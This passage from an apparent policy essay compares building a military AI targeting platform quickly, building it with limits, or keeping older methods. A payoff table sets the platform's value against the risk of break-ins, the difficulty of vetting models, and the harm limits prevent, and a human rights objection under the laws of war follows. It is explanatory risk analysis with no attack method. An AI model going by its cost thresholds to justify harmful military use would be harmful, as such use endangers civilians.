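| As above | −10 | 2 | −3 |
| Limits prevent only a tenth of the harm | −10 | −11 | −3 |
| Better vetting halves the chance of compromise | 0 | 4.5 | −3 |
| The platform is worth 60 | 40 | 37 | −3 |
| The platform is worth 60 and every break-in does twice the harm | 20 | 32 | −6 |
| The older methods lose 15 a year | −10 | 2 | −15 |

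People who think defenders can contain a break-in will usually prefer limits. People who doubt this, and also think nobody can vet the models, will prefer the older methods unless the platform is very valuable or the older methods were very insecure. If limits prevent only a tenth of the harm and the older methods lose 15 a year, building quickly is the least bad of the three choices.

Building quickly is the better choice in two situations. The first is when the platform is worth more than 50 units a year, because the limits reduce that value by 30 percent, which is then more than the 15 units of harm they prevent. Driscoll and Hegseth believe roughly this about a coming war. However, a war would also make a compromise more damaging, since an enemy would have reason to sabotage the platform instead of just reading it. If every break-in did twice the harm, the threshold would rise to 100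 units. The second situation is when vetting and ordinary security become so good that the yearly chance of a compromise falls below 1 percent, because the limits then prevent less harm than the value they take away.

The table leaves out the human rights groups' objection. Access Now and the other signatories think killing at this speed breaks the laws of war, even if nobody hacks the platform. If they are right, the platform does more harm the better it works, and vetting and containment would not resolve their objection.
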